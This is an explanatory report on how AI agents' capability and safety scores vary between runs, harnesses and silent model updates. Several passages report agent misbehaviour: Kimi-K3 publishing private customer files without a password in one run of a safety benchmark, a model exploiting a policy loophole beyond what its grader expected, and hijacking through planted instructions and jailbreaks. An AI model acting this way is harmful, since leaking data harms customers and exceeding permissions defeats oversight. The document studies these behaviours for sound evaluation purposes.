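# How stable AI agents' evaluation scores are when the underlying model is updated, and how to handle provisional results

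## What is an agent's score, and what can change when its model is updated?

An AI agent is a language model running inside software that lets it use tools and take many steps towards a goal. The model on its own only produces text. The software, which researchers call the harness or scaffold, turns that text into actions such as opening files and running commands, feeds the results back to the model, and determines when the run ends. Claude Code, for example, is a harness that the AI company Anthropic builds for its Claude models.

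Companies, researchers and governments give agents standard tests (benchmarks) and publish the results as scores. People use these scores to choose between agents, follow the field's progress, and judge whether an agent is safe enough to release. The scores work best for these purposes if the agent stays the same after the test, but the provider (the company that serves the model to users and testers) often changes the model or something around it.

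### How a test works

Most agent tests follow the pattern that Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes. The evaluator starts with a task, a single problem with a defined criterion for success. On SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark, each task is a bug report from a real software project. The evaluator places the agent in an environment, here an isolated copy of the project's code. A program called the harness shows the model the report, and the model reads files, edits them and runs commands until it finishes or reaches a limit. Then a grader checks the result. Here the grader is a set of software tests, and a solution passes only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking the others. The agent's score is the share of tasks it passes.

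A good grader checks what happened in the environment instead of relying on the agent's report. If an agent says it has booked a flight, the grader looks for the reservation in the database. Where no automatic check exists, a judge, either a person or a second language model, grades the work against written criteria. Graders make mistakes too. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task that its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result than the grader expected.

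The output of language models is partly random, so the same agent can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. The usual measure, pass@1, is the share of tasks an agent solves in a single attempt. Evaluators estimate it best by averaging several complete runs of the test. Pass@1 can make an agent look more reliable than it is, because an agent with a 75% chance of success on a task has only a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row.

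Some benchmarks give partial credit. In one task from *Harness-Bench* (2026), an agent that cleans up a file of sales data correctly but writes a poor report on it scores 0.79 out of 1. The score drops to zero if the agent breaks a safety rule, for instance by disclosing sensitive data. An update that made an agent a little more careless could therefore reduce its score on such a task to zero without making it less skilled.

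### Averages and margins of error

Suppose an evaluator runs an agent on the same 100 tasks four times, and the agent passes 56, 60, 62 and 62 of them. Its mean score is 60%.

The standard deviation measures how far single runs tend to fall from the mean. The four runs differ from the mean by −4, 0, 2 and 2 percentage points (going from 60% to 62% is a rise of two points). The squares of these differences add up to 24. Dividing by three, one fewer than the number of runs, gives 8. The standard deviation is the square root of 8, or about 2.8 points.

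The standard error describes the uncertainty in the mean. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, so here it is 2.8 / 2 = 1.4 points. Extra runs shrink the standard error but leave the standard deviation roughly unchanged.

A 95% confidence interval extends a multiple of the standard error on each side of the mean. The multiple is 1.96 for many runs but 3.18 for four, because four runs give a poor estimate of the spread. The interval here is 60% ± 4.5 percentage points, or 55.5% to 64.5%. If evaluators repeated the four runs and this calculation many times, about 95% of their intervals would contain the agent's true average on these tasks.

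The 100 tasks are a sample of all the work someone might give the agent, and another 100 would have produced a somewhat different score. For a single run with a pass rate *p* on *n* tasks, the usual estimate of the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). At 60% on 100 tasks, the standard error is 4.9 points and the 95% interval runs from about 50% to 70%. The spread between runs is the main concern when testing whether an update changed an agent's performance on a fixed set of tasks, but a claim that the agent has become better at programming in general also has to account for the choice of tasks.

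Chance can shift scores on small benchmarks by several points. The research group Epoch AI tried different prompts and sampling settings with one model on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions, and got average scores from 74% to 80%. It could not rule out chance, and it saw similar swings when it kept the implementation the same. This is consistent with the formula above, which gives a single score of 77% on 198 questions an interval of roughly 71% to 83%.

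### Capability scores and safety scores

A capability score measures how well an agent does useful work, and higher is better. A safety score measures how the agent behaves when someone asks it to cause harm, when someone tries to hijack it, or when it has an opportunity to misbehave. Whether a higher safety score is better depends on what the evaluator counts.

| Measure | What the evaluator counts | Better |
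|---|---|---|
| Refusal of harmful requests | Harmful requests that the agent declines | Higher |
| Over-refusal | Harmless requests that the agent declines | Lower |
| Resistance to planted instructions | Attacks that the agent ignores | Higher |
| Attack success rate | Attacks that the agent obeys | Lower |
| Misconduct | Runs in which the agent cheats, deceives or exceeds its permissions | Lower |

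Planted instructions are commands that an attacker hides in a web page, email or file, hoping the agent will read and obey them while it works. The third and fourth rows measure the same behaviour in opposite directions, so a "five-point rise" could be an improvement or a decline, depending on which one the tester reports. The first two rows should be read together, because an agent that refused everything would score perfectly on the first.

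Tests of dangerous abilities, such as hacking, measure capability, but developers run them for safety reasons. A higher score means the agent is more useful to defenders but also poses a larger risk if its safeguards fail.

Capability and safety do not necessarily improve together. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), quotes OpenAI's safety report on those two models, released in November 2026. OpenAI called them its most capable models yet for cybersecurity, but reported that they had become worse at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. OpenAI then adjusted which high-risk requests the models refuse. A refusal rate measured before that adjustment may no longer be accurate.

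### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. Its score depends on how efficiently the agent plays, so a score of 50% does not mean that the agent won half the games. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, defines the score for each completed level as the number of actions in a human baseline divided by the number the agent took, squared. If the human baseline is 10 actions and the agent takes 100, the level earns (10/100)² = 1%. Later levels count for more, and the total is an average over all the games.

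In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on this test, but it scored 70.3% with a different harness, which accounts for the gap. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, reported both scores in an announcement that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). ARC Prize's standard harness is minimal, works the same way for every provider, and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The other harness, the "Provider Adapter", uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the history when it grows too long.

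The previous model, GPT-6 Astra, shows the same gap, and its score also depends on reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much a model thinks before it answers. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), its score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% across effort settings on the standard harness, but only from 96.7% to 99.9% on the adapter. Judged by each model's best score, the update from GPT-6 to GPT-6.2 looks like a gain of 7.6 points on the standard harness but only 0.1 points on the adapter, where the older model had left almost no room for improvement. Chance also affects these comparisons by an unknown amount, because ARC Prize's testing policy is to use a single run without averaging.

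A few months earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported that keeping the reasoning and condensing the history raised an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in the higher number, though ARC Prize's later tests of GPT-6 Astra point the same way. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models under equal conditions, and the adapter harness to show what a model can do with the features its provider built for it. It now publishes both results with labels.

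The effect also appears outside puzzle games. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) cite results from SWE-bench Pro, a harder programming benchmark. Six leading models scored within 4.9 points of one another on a shared harness, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on that harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. They argue that on long tasks, the harness often matters more than the model when models are of similar strength. That is probably too strong as a general rule. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely different harnesses agree on the ranking of the same models. Agreement ranged from 0.15 on a web-browsing benchmark to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard (higher values mean closer agreement), though both estimates have wide margins of error. Still, anyone measuring the effect of a model update should keep the harness and settings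 fixed as far as the provider allows.

### What a provider can change

A model update, in the broad sense that matters for scores, is any change by the provider to the model or to the way it serves the model that can alter behaviour. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, catalogue such changes. The main ones are:

- The weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Further training changes them.
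- Numerical precision. A provider can store the weights with fewer digits, which makes the model cheaper to run and can slightly change its answers.
- The system prompt, the standing instructions that come before every conversation. In April 2026 Anthropic told Claude Code to be less wordy, found that this and other prompt changes had hurt its coding, and withdrew the instruction four days later.
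- Safety classifiers, separate programs that screen requests and answers. A stricter classifier can raise a refusal rate and lower a capability score while the model stays the same.
- Routing, which decides which model handles a request. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) notes that Claude Fable 5.2's score on one benchmark covered 113 of 122 tasks, because the leaderboard excluded nine that had used a fallback model.
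- Reasoning effort. In March 2026 Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default from high to medium because the interface seemed to freeze during long spells of thinking, as InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) recounts.
- Tools, such as web search or the ability to run code, and the documents that the system can look up.

Only the first two items alter the model itself. The Claude Code changes did not alter the model's weights or the API, the interface through which other companies' software calls the model. A tester of Claude Code might well have seen a drop in scores that a tester calling the same model through the API would have had no reason to see.

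Updates also differ in how visible they are. The most visible is a new named version, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed GPT-6 Astra. Behind these names are snapshots, which are fixed versions of a model with their own identifiers. Providers also offer aliases, which are names they can point to a newer snapshot at any time. The Chinese company DeepSeek kept the name deepseek-chat while replacing the model behind it several times. DeepSeek recorded the changes in its release notes, but evaluators who had written down only the alias, without the date, could not tell later which model they had tested. A silent update is a change that the provider does not publicly tie to a named version and a date. An unannounced change to a safety classifier or to routing counts as one under Abraham and Bucknall's definition, even if the weights stay the same.

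Testing a snapshot instead of an alias removes one source of confusion, but others remain. The identifier is only the provider's claim about what it is serving, and the provider may change the classifiers and prompts around a snapshot without changing the identifier.

A published score may describe a system that nobody can use any more. *Claw-Eval* (2026), another agent benchmark, does not test inside commercial harnesses, partly because no one can reproduce a score once the company updates the harness. Its own fixed harness solves that problem, but few customers use an agent in that form. The problem is more serious for safety scores. A regulator or customer may treat a refusal rate measured in the spring as evidence about the agent they are assessing in the autumn, when the provider has since changed the model, the classifier or both. The old figure may still be roughly right if the update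 was small, but they cannot tell that from the product's name.

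## How much does a score vary when nothing has been changed?

Rerunning a test with the same model, harness, settings and tasks usually gives a different score. This variation is the baseline for judging any update. A two-point drop after an update means little if the agent's score already varies by two points between runs.

### Ten runs of each agent

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured this variation on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They used three models with downloadable weights: Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (Qwen3-32B with further training for programming) and the larger Devstral-2. They ran each model in both nano-agent, their own minimal harness, and R2E-Gym, a more elaborate one.

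They also tried two temperatures. Temperature is the setting that controls how randomly the model chooses the next token, which is a word or part of a word. At temperature 0 the model always chooses the most probable token. Three models, two harnesses and two temperatures make twelve configurations, and ten runs of each gave 60,000 attempts. The table shows each configuration's mean score and, after the ± sign, the standard deviation between its runs.

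| Model | Harness | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 16.4% ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

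The best and worst of the ten runs were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart, depending on the configuration. Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym at its recommended temperature, for example, scored from 21.4% to 26.4%. The standard deviations ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of about 1.5. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two runs of an unchanged agent will differ by more than two points about a third of the time, so small changes take many runs to confirm.

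Published tables still often rest on single runs. *ORAgentBench* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compares fourteen agents on 107 planning and scheduling problems. It reports a three-run average for one agent and a single run for each of the other thirteen.

The three models are well behind today's best, but newer agents' scores vary too. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can make whole applications run faster, reports three runs each for eight recent agents. The standard deviation of each agent's scores ranges from 0.6 to 3.9 points. The top agent, Hy4-Preview, scored 34.6%, 32.7% and 40.2%. The same agents came first, second and last in every round, and only agents with similar scores swapped places. Noise of this size matters most when two results are close, as they often are before and after an update.

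### From one token to a different outcome

A language model writes one token at a time, and each choice depends on all the text before it. Once two runs differ by a single token, the probabilities of all later tokens differ too. The agent may then run a different command and get back different information, which makes the two runs diverge further.

Bjarnason and colleagues traced this in a task from Django, a toolkit for building websites. The agent had to change a class called Paginator so that a program could loop over its pages. Two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 were identical for the first 93 tokens. At the 94th, the agent began describing a plan to search for the class in the first run and a plan to check Django's source code in the second. In the first run, it then searched a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and broke the program. In the second, it searched the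 whole directory, looked at the code more carefully and solved the task.

Setting the temperature to 0 should in theory eliminate variation between runs, because it removes the deliberate randomness. Some variation remains because computers keep a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds back to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding error in the last digit can change which one ranks first.

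The order of the additions changes because servers process many users' requests together in a batch to save money, and the software may divide up its sums differently for different batch sizes. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) relays this explanation from Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company. The calculation can be repeatable for one batch size, but users can't control which batch their request joins, so the same request can get a different answer when the server is busier.

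Hardware also contributes to the variation. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that spreading a model over four graphics processors instead of two generally made its token probabilities less repeatable, and that calculating with more digits largely solved the problem. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes software that makes a model's output exactly repeatable but somewhat slower. Evaluators can install such software only on machines they control. Bjarnason and colleagues hosted two of their three models themselves and the scores still varied, so controlling the machines is not enough by itself.

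Temperature 0 delayed the split between runs but did not make the scores steadier. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, two runs typically first differed at token 5 at the recommended temperature and at token 56 at temperature 0, both within the first 1% of the run. The standard deviation was higher at temperature 0 in four of the six pairs in the table and lower in none. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, so the increases could be chance.

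Setting the temperature to 0 also lowered DeepSWE-preview's score, by 11 points in one harness and 15 in the other. An evaluator who chooses this setting to get repeatable results may end up measuring a much weaker agent, with no gain in repeatability.

Bjarnason and colleagues expect results to vary more on longer tasks, because early differences between runs have more time to grow. This is plausible, but they did not test it. Runs that diverge early often end with the same result, since they can reach the same correct fix by different routes.

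### Which tasks cause the variation

If an agent had the same 63.5% chance of solving each of 500 tasks, its scores would have a standard deviation of 2.2 points between runs. Devstral-2 in nano-agent averaged 63.5%, but its standard deviation was only 1.1 points. The spread is smaller because an agent solves some tasks every time and others never, so only the remaining tasks make its score vary.

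*AgentLens* (2026), another test of programming agents, shows how many tasks an agent can pass on one run and fail on another. Its developers ran one agent five times on 32 test cases, using GLM-5.1, a mid-range model they chose because they expected its results to vary. The agent passed 15 cases every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16. The overall score still had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale, because failures on some cases offset successes on others.

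A stronger agent on easier tasks looks steadier. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), GPT-6 Astra operated a desktop computer through the same 50 tasks five times. It earned full credit on 42 tasks in all five runs, on two tasks in four runs, and on six tasks in none. Its mean score was 90.8%, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points. Each task is worth two points, so the two tasks with mixed results would be enough to produce that spread if both failed in the same run.

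An update can change how much a score varies as well as its average. Scores will become steadier if the new version reliably completes some tasks that the old one completed only sometimes, and less steady if it occasionally completes tasks that the old one reliably failed. Evaluators cannot assume that the variation they measured for the old version still applies to the new one.

Two measures show how consistent an agent is. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all *k* succeed. When an agent has solved a task in *c* of *m* attempts, the estimates for that task are:

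pass@k = 1 − C(*m* − *c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*)

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*)

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The benchmark's result is the average over all tasks. If an agent solves a task in 6 of 10 attempts, pass@1 for that task is 60%, pass@3 is 97% (1 − 4/120), and pass^3 is 17% (20/120).

DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym solved 34.4% of tasks in a single attempt (pass@1), 52.9% in at least one of five attempts (pass@5) and 15.5% in all five (pass^5). Devstral-2 in nano-agent was more consistent, with a pass@1 of 63.5%, a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%. The largest gap between pass@1 and pass@5 in any configuration was 24.9 points, for Devstral-2 in R2E-Gym at temperature 0.

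Other benchmarks show similar gaps. On *SWE Atlas* (2026), which covers a wider range of programming work, scores drop by a factor of two to three between pass@3 and pass^3. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on office tasks that span several web applications. Taking the best of three attempts raised the average score of the four models tested by roughly eight points. Anyone comparing two versions of an agent should check that both scores use the same measure, because a switch from one attempt to the best of three could easily be mistaken for an improvement from the update.

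Agents built on better models still give inconsistent results. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models spanning two years and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. Their definition of reliability includes consistency, but also how agents cope with faults and reworded instructions, and whether they can tell when they are likely to fail.

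### Intraclass correlation

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, propose measuring consistency with the intraclass correlation, a single number borrowed from psychology and medicine. It compares two kinds of variance (the square of the standard deviation). Between-task variance reflects how much the agent's success rate differs between tasks, and within-task variance reflects how much its results differ when it repeats the same task.

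Intraclass correlation = between-task variance / (between-task variance + within-task variance)

Two agents can both average 50% on 100 tasks but differ in how much their scores vary between runs. If an agent always solves the same 50 tasks, its within-task variance is zero, its intraclass correlation is 1, and it scores exactly 50% in every run. If an agent has an even chance on every task, its between-task variance is zero, its intraclass correlation is 0, and its scores have a standard deviation of five points.

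Mustahsan and colleagues ran two models with web search 64 times on each question in GAIA, a test of multi-step research questions. On the hardest level, GPT-4o scored 6.6% with an intraclass correlation of 0.30, and GPT-5 scored 44.2% with a correlation of 0.63. They treat correlations of 0.75 and above as good, from 0.5 to 0.75 as moderate, and anything lower as poor. The estimates settled after 8 to 16 attempts per question on the easier levels and about 32 on the hardest.

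The researchers' figures imply that GPT-5's score was less repeatable than GPT-4o's, although they conclude that GPT-5 is more consistent as well as more capable. GPT-5's within-task variance, calculated from its intraclass correlation, was about 0.094, more than twice GPT-4o's 0.044. With 26 questions on this level, these variances imply a standard deviation between runs of about six points for GPT-5 and four for GPT-4o. GPT-5 had the better intraclass correlation only because the between-task variance grew even faster than the within-task variance. GPT-4o failed nearly everything, which left its scores little room to vary.

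Intraclass correlation measures how well a test separates easy tasks from hard ones for a given agent. Within-task variance is more useful for judging an update on a fixed set of tasks, because it determines how far the score moves by chance. Some of that variance may come from the grader. Mustahsan and colleagues used a language model as the grader and did not check whether it graded the same answer the same way each time.

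### The computer the agent works on

The limits of the computer an agent works on can decide whether it succeeds on a programming test. *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes how Anthropic discovered this on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. Anthropic's scores did not match the public leaderboard, and as many as 6% of tasks were failing because of errors in its computing cluster. Most of these errors had nothing to do with the model's ability.

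The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system enforced the recommendation as a strict limit and shut down any task that exceeded it, even for a moment. The leaderboard's system allowed short spikes.

Anthropic then ran the same Claude model, harness and tasks under six resource settings, from the strict limit to no limit. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 0.5%, and the success rate rose by six percentage points. Chance alone would produce a difference that large less than 1% of the time.

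Raising the limit to three times the recommendation cut errors to 2.1% but changed the score by no more than chance could explain, since most of the tasks that had crashed would have failed anyway. Raising it further cut errors by only another 1.6 percentage points but increased the success rate by almost four, because the additional memory allowed agents to use methods that had been impossible before. On one statistical task, some models begin by installing a large collection of standard software, which exhausts a small computer's memory before they have written any code. Others write the mathematics themselves and need far less memory.

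This matters for updates because a new version may behave differently. If it tends to install large packages, its score could fall on a machine with tight resource limits and rise on one with looser limits. An evaluator who saw only one result would draw the wrong conclusion.

The effect is smaller on tasks that need less memory. Anthropic found that five times the usual memory raised the score by 1.54 points on 227 SWE-bench problems with ten attempts each. It advises readers to be sceptical of leaderboard gaps below three points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their setups.

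Anthropic also reports anecdotally that pass rates shift with the time of day, probably because its API responds more slowly when traffic is heavy. The company did not measure the effect, but its suggested remedy, spreading runs across different times of day and several days, is easy enough to adopt anyway. Without it, an evaluator who tests the old version at night and the new one at midday could mistake slow responses for a weaker model.

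### Different harnesses and hosts

Scores can vary much more between setups than between runs of the same setup. In the table above, Devstral-2 scored 63.5% in one harness and 34.9% in the other. Epoch AI reports that switching the harness on SWE-bench Verified changed scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

The connection between harness and model can also affect scores. Epoch AI cites a report from MiniMax, a Chinese developer, that its model scored 23 points higher on the customer-service test tau-bench through the company's own interface than through a widely used standard one. *V³AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes a mismatch that can do damage. When the researchers connected GPT-5.5 to Claude Code, the harness sent back readable summaries of the model's earlier reasoning but dropped the encrypted reasoning itself, so the model had to take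 each new step without it.

Scores for open-weight models can also vary by host, because many companies serve the same weights. Epoch AI tested five such models through a range of hosts on the multiple-choice test GPQA-Diamond, averaging four runs each time. Every model's score differed from host to host. Some hosts rejected requests because of usage limits, some returned empty or incomplete answers, and some cut answers off earlier than they had advertised. In one case the reasoning-effort setting never reached the host, so a model performed the same at low, medium and high effort.

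Epoch AI counted a question as wrong if errors persisted after repeated tries. It does not do this for its own leaderboard, so the comparison probably exaggerates the differences that a careful evaluator would publish. However, the comparison does show the differences that can arise when no one checks the logs.

Hosts also did noticeably worse with GLM-4.6, which was new at the time, than with established models such as Qwen3. Epoch AI considers this typical, since new models often arrive with bugs that hosts fix over time. The comparison covers only one new model, but if the pattern holds, evaluators who publish quickly will often test a model when hosts are serving it at its worst. Its score could then rise over the following weeks even though its weights haven't changed.

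### Safety scores

Most of the repeated-run data comes from capability tests, but the same mechanism should apply to safety, because an agent also chooses tokens when it decides whether to take a harmful action. In an example from Feng and colleagues, a user asked the model Kimi-K3 to make private customer files available without a password. In one run the model recognised the danger and considered pausing, but decided that the harness's instruction to work autonomously ruled that out and published the files. In another run it concluded that the same instruction did not override safety judgement, and stopped.

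Their benchmark includes repeated runs, which safety tests usually lack. It contains 212 programming tasks in which an agent in a sealed environment can cause a specific harm, such as leaking a password or deleting protected data, and software checks whether the harm occurred. The researchers tested 51 combinations of 11 models and five harnesses, with four runs of each. They counted a task only if the agent had completed a harmless version of it all four times, so that an agent could not look safe just because it was unable to do the task.

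The harm rates of the 11 models had standard deviations of 0.40 to 1.22 points between runs. These figures look smaller than the coding figures partly because each combines a model's results across all its harnesses, which evens out some of the variation. If the results vary independently, the spread for a single harness would be roughly twice as large, or about one to three points, which is close to what Bjarnason and colleagues found for coding. The harm-rate figures also leave out some of the infrastructure noise that an ordinary test would include, because attempts that timed out or hit technical errors were repeated.

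On this evidence, the variation in coding scores is a reasonable first guess for how much scores vary on safety tests where harm is common. But the evidence comes from only one benchmark, which tests programming agents, so it is weak evidence of, for example, how much refusal rates vary in ordinary conversation.

The average can also hide harm that occurs in only some runs. Across all the combinations, agents caused harm on 46.0% of tasks in a single run, but on 55.0% in at least one of four runs. Claude Opus 4.8 was tested on 769 pairings of a task with a harness. The agent never caused harm in 574, always did in 103, and sometimes did in 92. On average, a single run would have missed 48 of the 195 pairings in which it caused harm at least once. An attacker who can keep trying needs to succeed only once, so the rate over several attempts is often more relevant.

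*Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) recommends that security tests report the worst result and the frequency of critical failures alongside the average. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score for a similar reason. An agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would look excellent on average.

Rare catastrophic failures are hard to measure. An agent with a 1% chance of a catastrophic action on each attempt has a 37% chance of completing 100 attempts without one. If an update doubled that risk to 2%, the agent's expected score would change by only one point, and 13% of 100-attempt tests would still record no failure.

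## How far do capability and safety scores move between model versions?

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) tested the March and June 2023 API snapshots of OpenAI's GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 on the same eight sets of tasks. Several scores moved by tens of points in three months, some up and some down. In the best-known result, GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite numbers fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

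### A change of habit or a loss of ability

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, objected that the first version of the paper tested only prime numbers. A model that can't do the task would score 100% on such a test by always answering "prime" and zero by always answering "composite". When Narayanan and Kapoor added 500 composite numbers with no factor below 30, the March GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". In most cases the models did not do the arithmetic. The March GPT-4 would list the divisors to try, then answer without trying them.

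They argue more generally that a model's abilities change more slowly than its behaviour. A model gets its abilities mainly in a first stage of training, which takes months and which companies do not repeat. Companies regularly redo a cheaper stage, fine-tuning, which shapes how the model responds. An update can therefore change how a model responds to a prompt while leaving its abilities much the same.

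The figures of 84.0% and 51.1% come from a later version of the paper, which used 500 primes and 500 composites. This did not entirely remove the problem, because Chen and colleagues drew the composites at random from the range 1,000 to 20,000, where about two-thirds of composites are even or end in 5. A model that called those numbers composite and all others prime would score about 84%. The March model may have done better than that on some numbers and worse on others, but its score alone is not evidence that it could do more than check the last digit. The June model called 98.7% of the numbers composite, which limits its score to about 51% on a balanced set.

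The programming result has a similar explanation. The share of GPT-4's answers that ran as submitted fell from 52% to 10% because the June version wrapped its code in formatting marks, although the prompt asked for code only. With the extra text removed, the share that passed the tests rose from 52% in the earlier version to 70% in the June version. Whether the update raised or lowered the score therefore depended on whether the marks counted as errors.

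One of the eight tasks used an agent, which searched Wikipedia to answer questions that needed several facts. It ran in a ready-made ReAct harness, in which the model alternates between reasoning and actions. GPT-4's share of exactly correct answers rose from 1.2% to 37.8%, while GPT-3.5's fell by almost nine points. In the case Chen and colleagues examined, the March GPT-4 found the right answer but didn't put it in the format the harness required, so the harness returned an error. Some of GPT-4's gain therefore probably reflects a better fit between model and harness. Keeping the harness fixed removes one cause of score changes, but the remaining changes may not reflect ability alone.

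Narayanan and Kapoor accept that users may not care about the distinction, since a product that relied on the old behaviour breaks either way. It matters more to people who want to know what an update did. A change in behaviour can often be undone with a new prompt or a more tolerant grader.

### Recent capability gains

Independent evaluators published results for several pairs of versions in 2026. Ai2, a nonprofit research institute, tested models on more than 2,400 scientific research problems in a single ReAct harness (*AstaBench update*, 2026). The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy and had agents try to break into it (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). The table also includes the first section's ARC-AGI-3 scores on the standard harness.

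| Test | Older version | Newer version | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AstaBench | Claude Opus 4.6: 55.3% | Claude Opus 4.7: 58.0% | +2.7 |
| AstaBench | GPT-5.4: 46.5% | GPT-5.5: 52.9% | +6.4 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra: 62.7% | GPT-6.2 Astra: 70.3% | +7.6 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol: 0% of runs | GPT-6 Astra: 100% of completed runs | +100 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra: 100% of completed runs | GPT-6.2 Astra: 100% of completed runs | 0 |

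Opus 4.7's 2.7-point gain came almost entirely from End-to-End Discovery, one of AstaBench's four categories, in which the agent has to turn a research idea into working code and a written report. Its score there rose by 10.2 points, which adds about 2.6 points to the overall score if the four categories count equally. Opus 4.7 did slightly worse than its predecessor on writing and running code. Ai2's announcement gives no margins of error, so the small loss could be chance, but a customer who wanted the model for coding had little reason to expect an improvement.

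Opus 4.7 also took 54% more steps on End-to-End Discovery and cost about 62% more per problem on average across the whole benchmark. Ai2 warns that a Claude model judges End-to-End Discovery. This is a bigger concern when comparing Claude with GPT than when comparing two Claude versions, because a judge biased towards its own family would presumably favour both versions about equally.

Scores on Zero Energy move so sharply partly because the task gives no partial credit. The agent starts with no login and succeeds only if it recovers the password data of one particular administrator. On a task with many steps, a modest improvement at each step can greatly raise the success rate. An agent that completes each of 20 independent steps 90% of the time finishes the whole task in 12% of runs, and at 98% per step it finishes in 67%. AstaBench reports a similar gap between completing steps and completing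 tasks. On the benchmark's hardest end-to-end tasks, Ai2's best agent in 2025 often completed 60% to 70% of the required steps but finished only 3% of the tasks perfectly. A jump from zero to 100% therefore doesn't show how close the older agent was to succeeding.

The last row of the table has the opposite problem. Both versions of Astra broke in every time, so the success rate could not rise, yet the median run shortened from 42.6 hours to 15.4 and its cost fell from $429 to $168. A 24-hour limit would have turned at least half of the older model's successes into failures, but at most half of the newer model's. A test with that limit would have recorded a large gain in success rate, while AISI's test recorded none. AISI has found more generally that raising the cap on an agent's computing budget changes how fast the best models appear to be improving.

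These results are for models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so they measure what the models can do but don't predict what an ordinary customer would get. A fault in the simulated network's router also gave the agents a better starting position than AISI intended.

### Tasks won and lost behind an average

Suppose an agent solved 60 of 100 tasks before an update and 64 after it. The four-point gain could mean that it kept everything it could do and added four tasks. It could also mean this:

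| | Solved after | Failed after |
|---|---|---|
| **Solved before** | 48 | 12 |
| **Failed before** | 16 | 24 |

Here the updated agent failed 12 tasks that the old version had passed, and passed 16 that the old version had failed. The average rose by only four points, although 28 results changed. Researchers call this churn. A customer whose work resembles the 12 newly failed tasks has a worse product, even though the average rose.

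Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4's accuracy on questions from the US medical licensing exam fell from 86.6% to 82.4% between March and June, while 12.2% of its answers changed. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by only 0.8 points, but 27.9% of its answers changed. Some of those changes replaced one wrong answer with another, so they count as churn in answers but not in passes and failures.

Not all of this is the update's doing, since some results also flip between two runs of an unchanged agent. Ning and Li (2026), in *Same Agent, Different Answers*, correct for this by running each version at least twice and subtracting:

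excess churn = disagreement between versions − average disagreement between repeat runs of one version

Suppose that in the example above, two runs of the old version disagree on 18 tasks and two runs of the new version disagree on 14. The average is 16, so repetition alone would produce about 16 flips, and the 28 flips between versions exceed that by 12.

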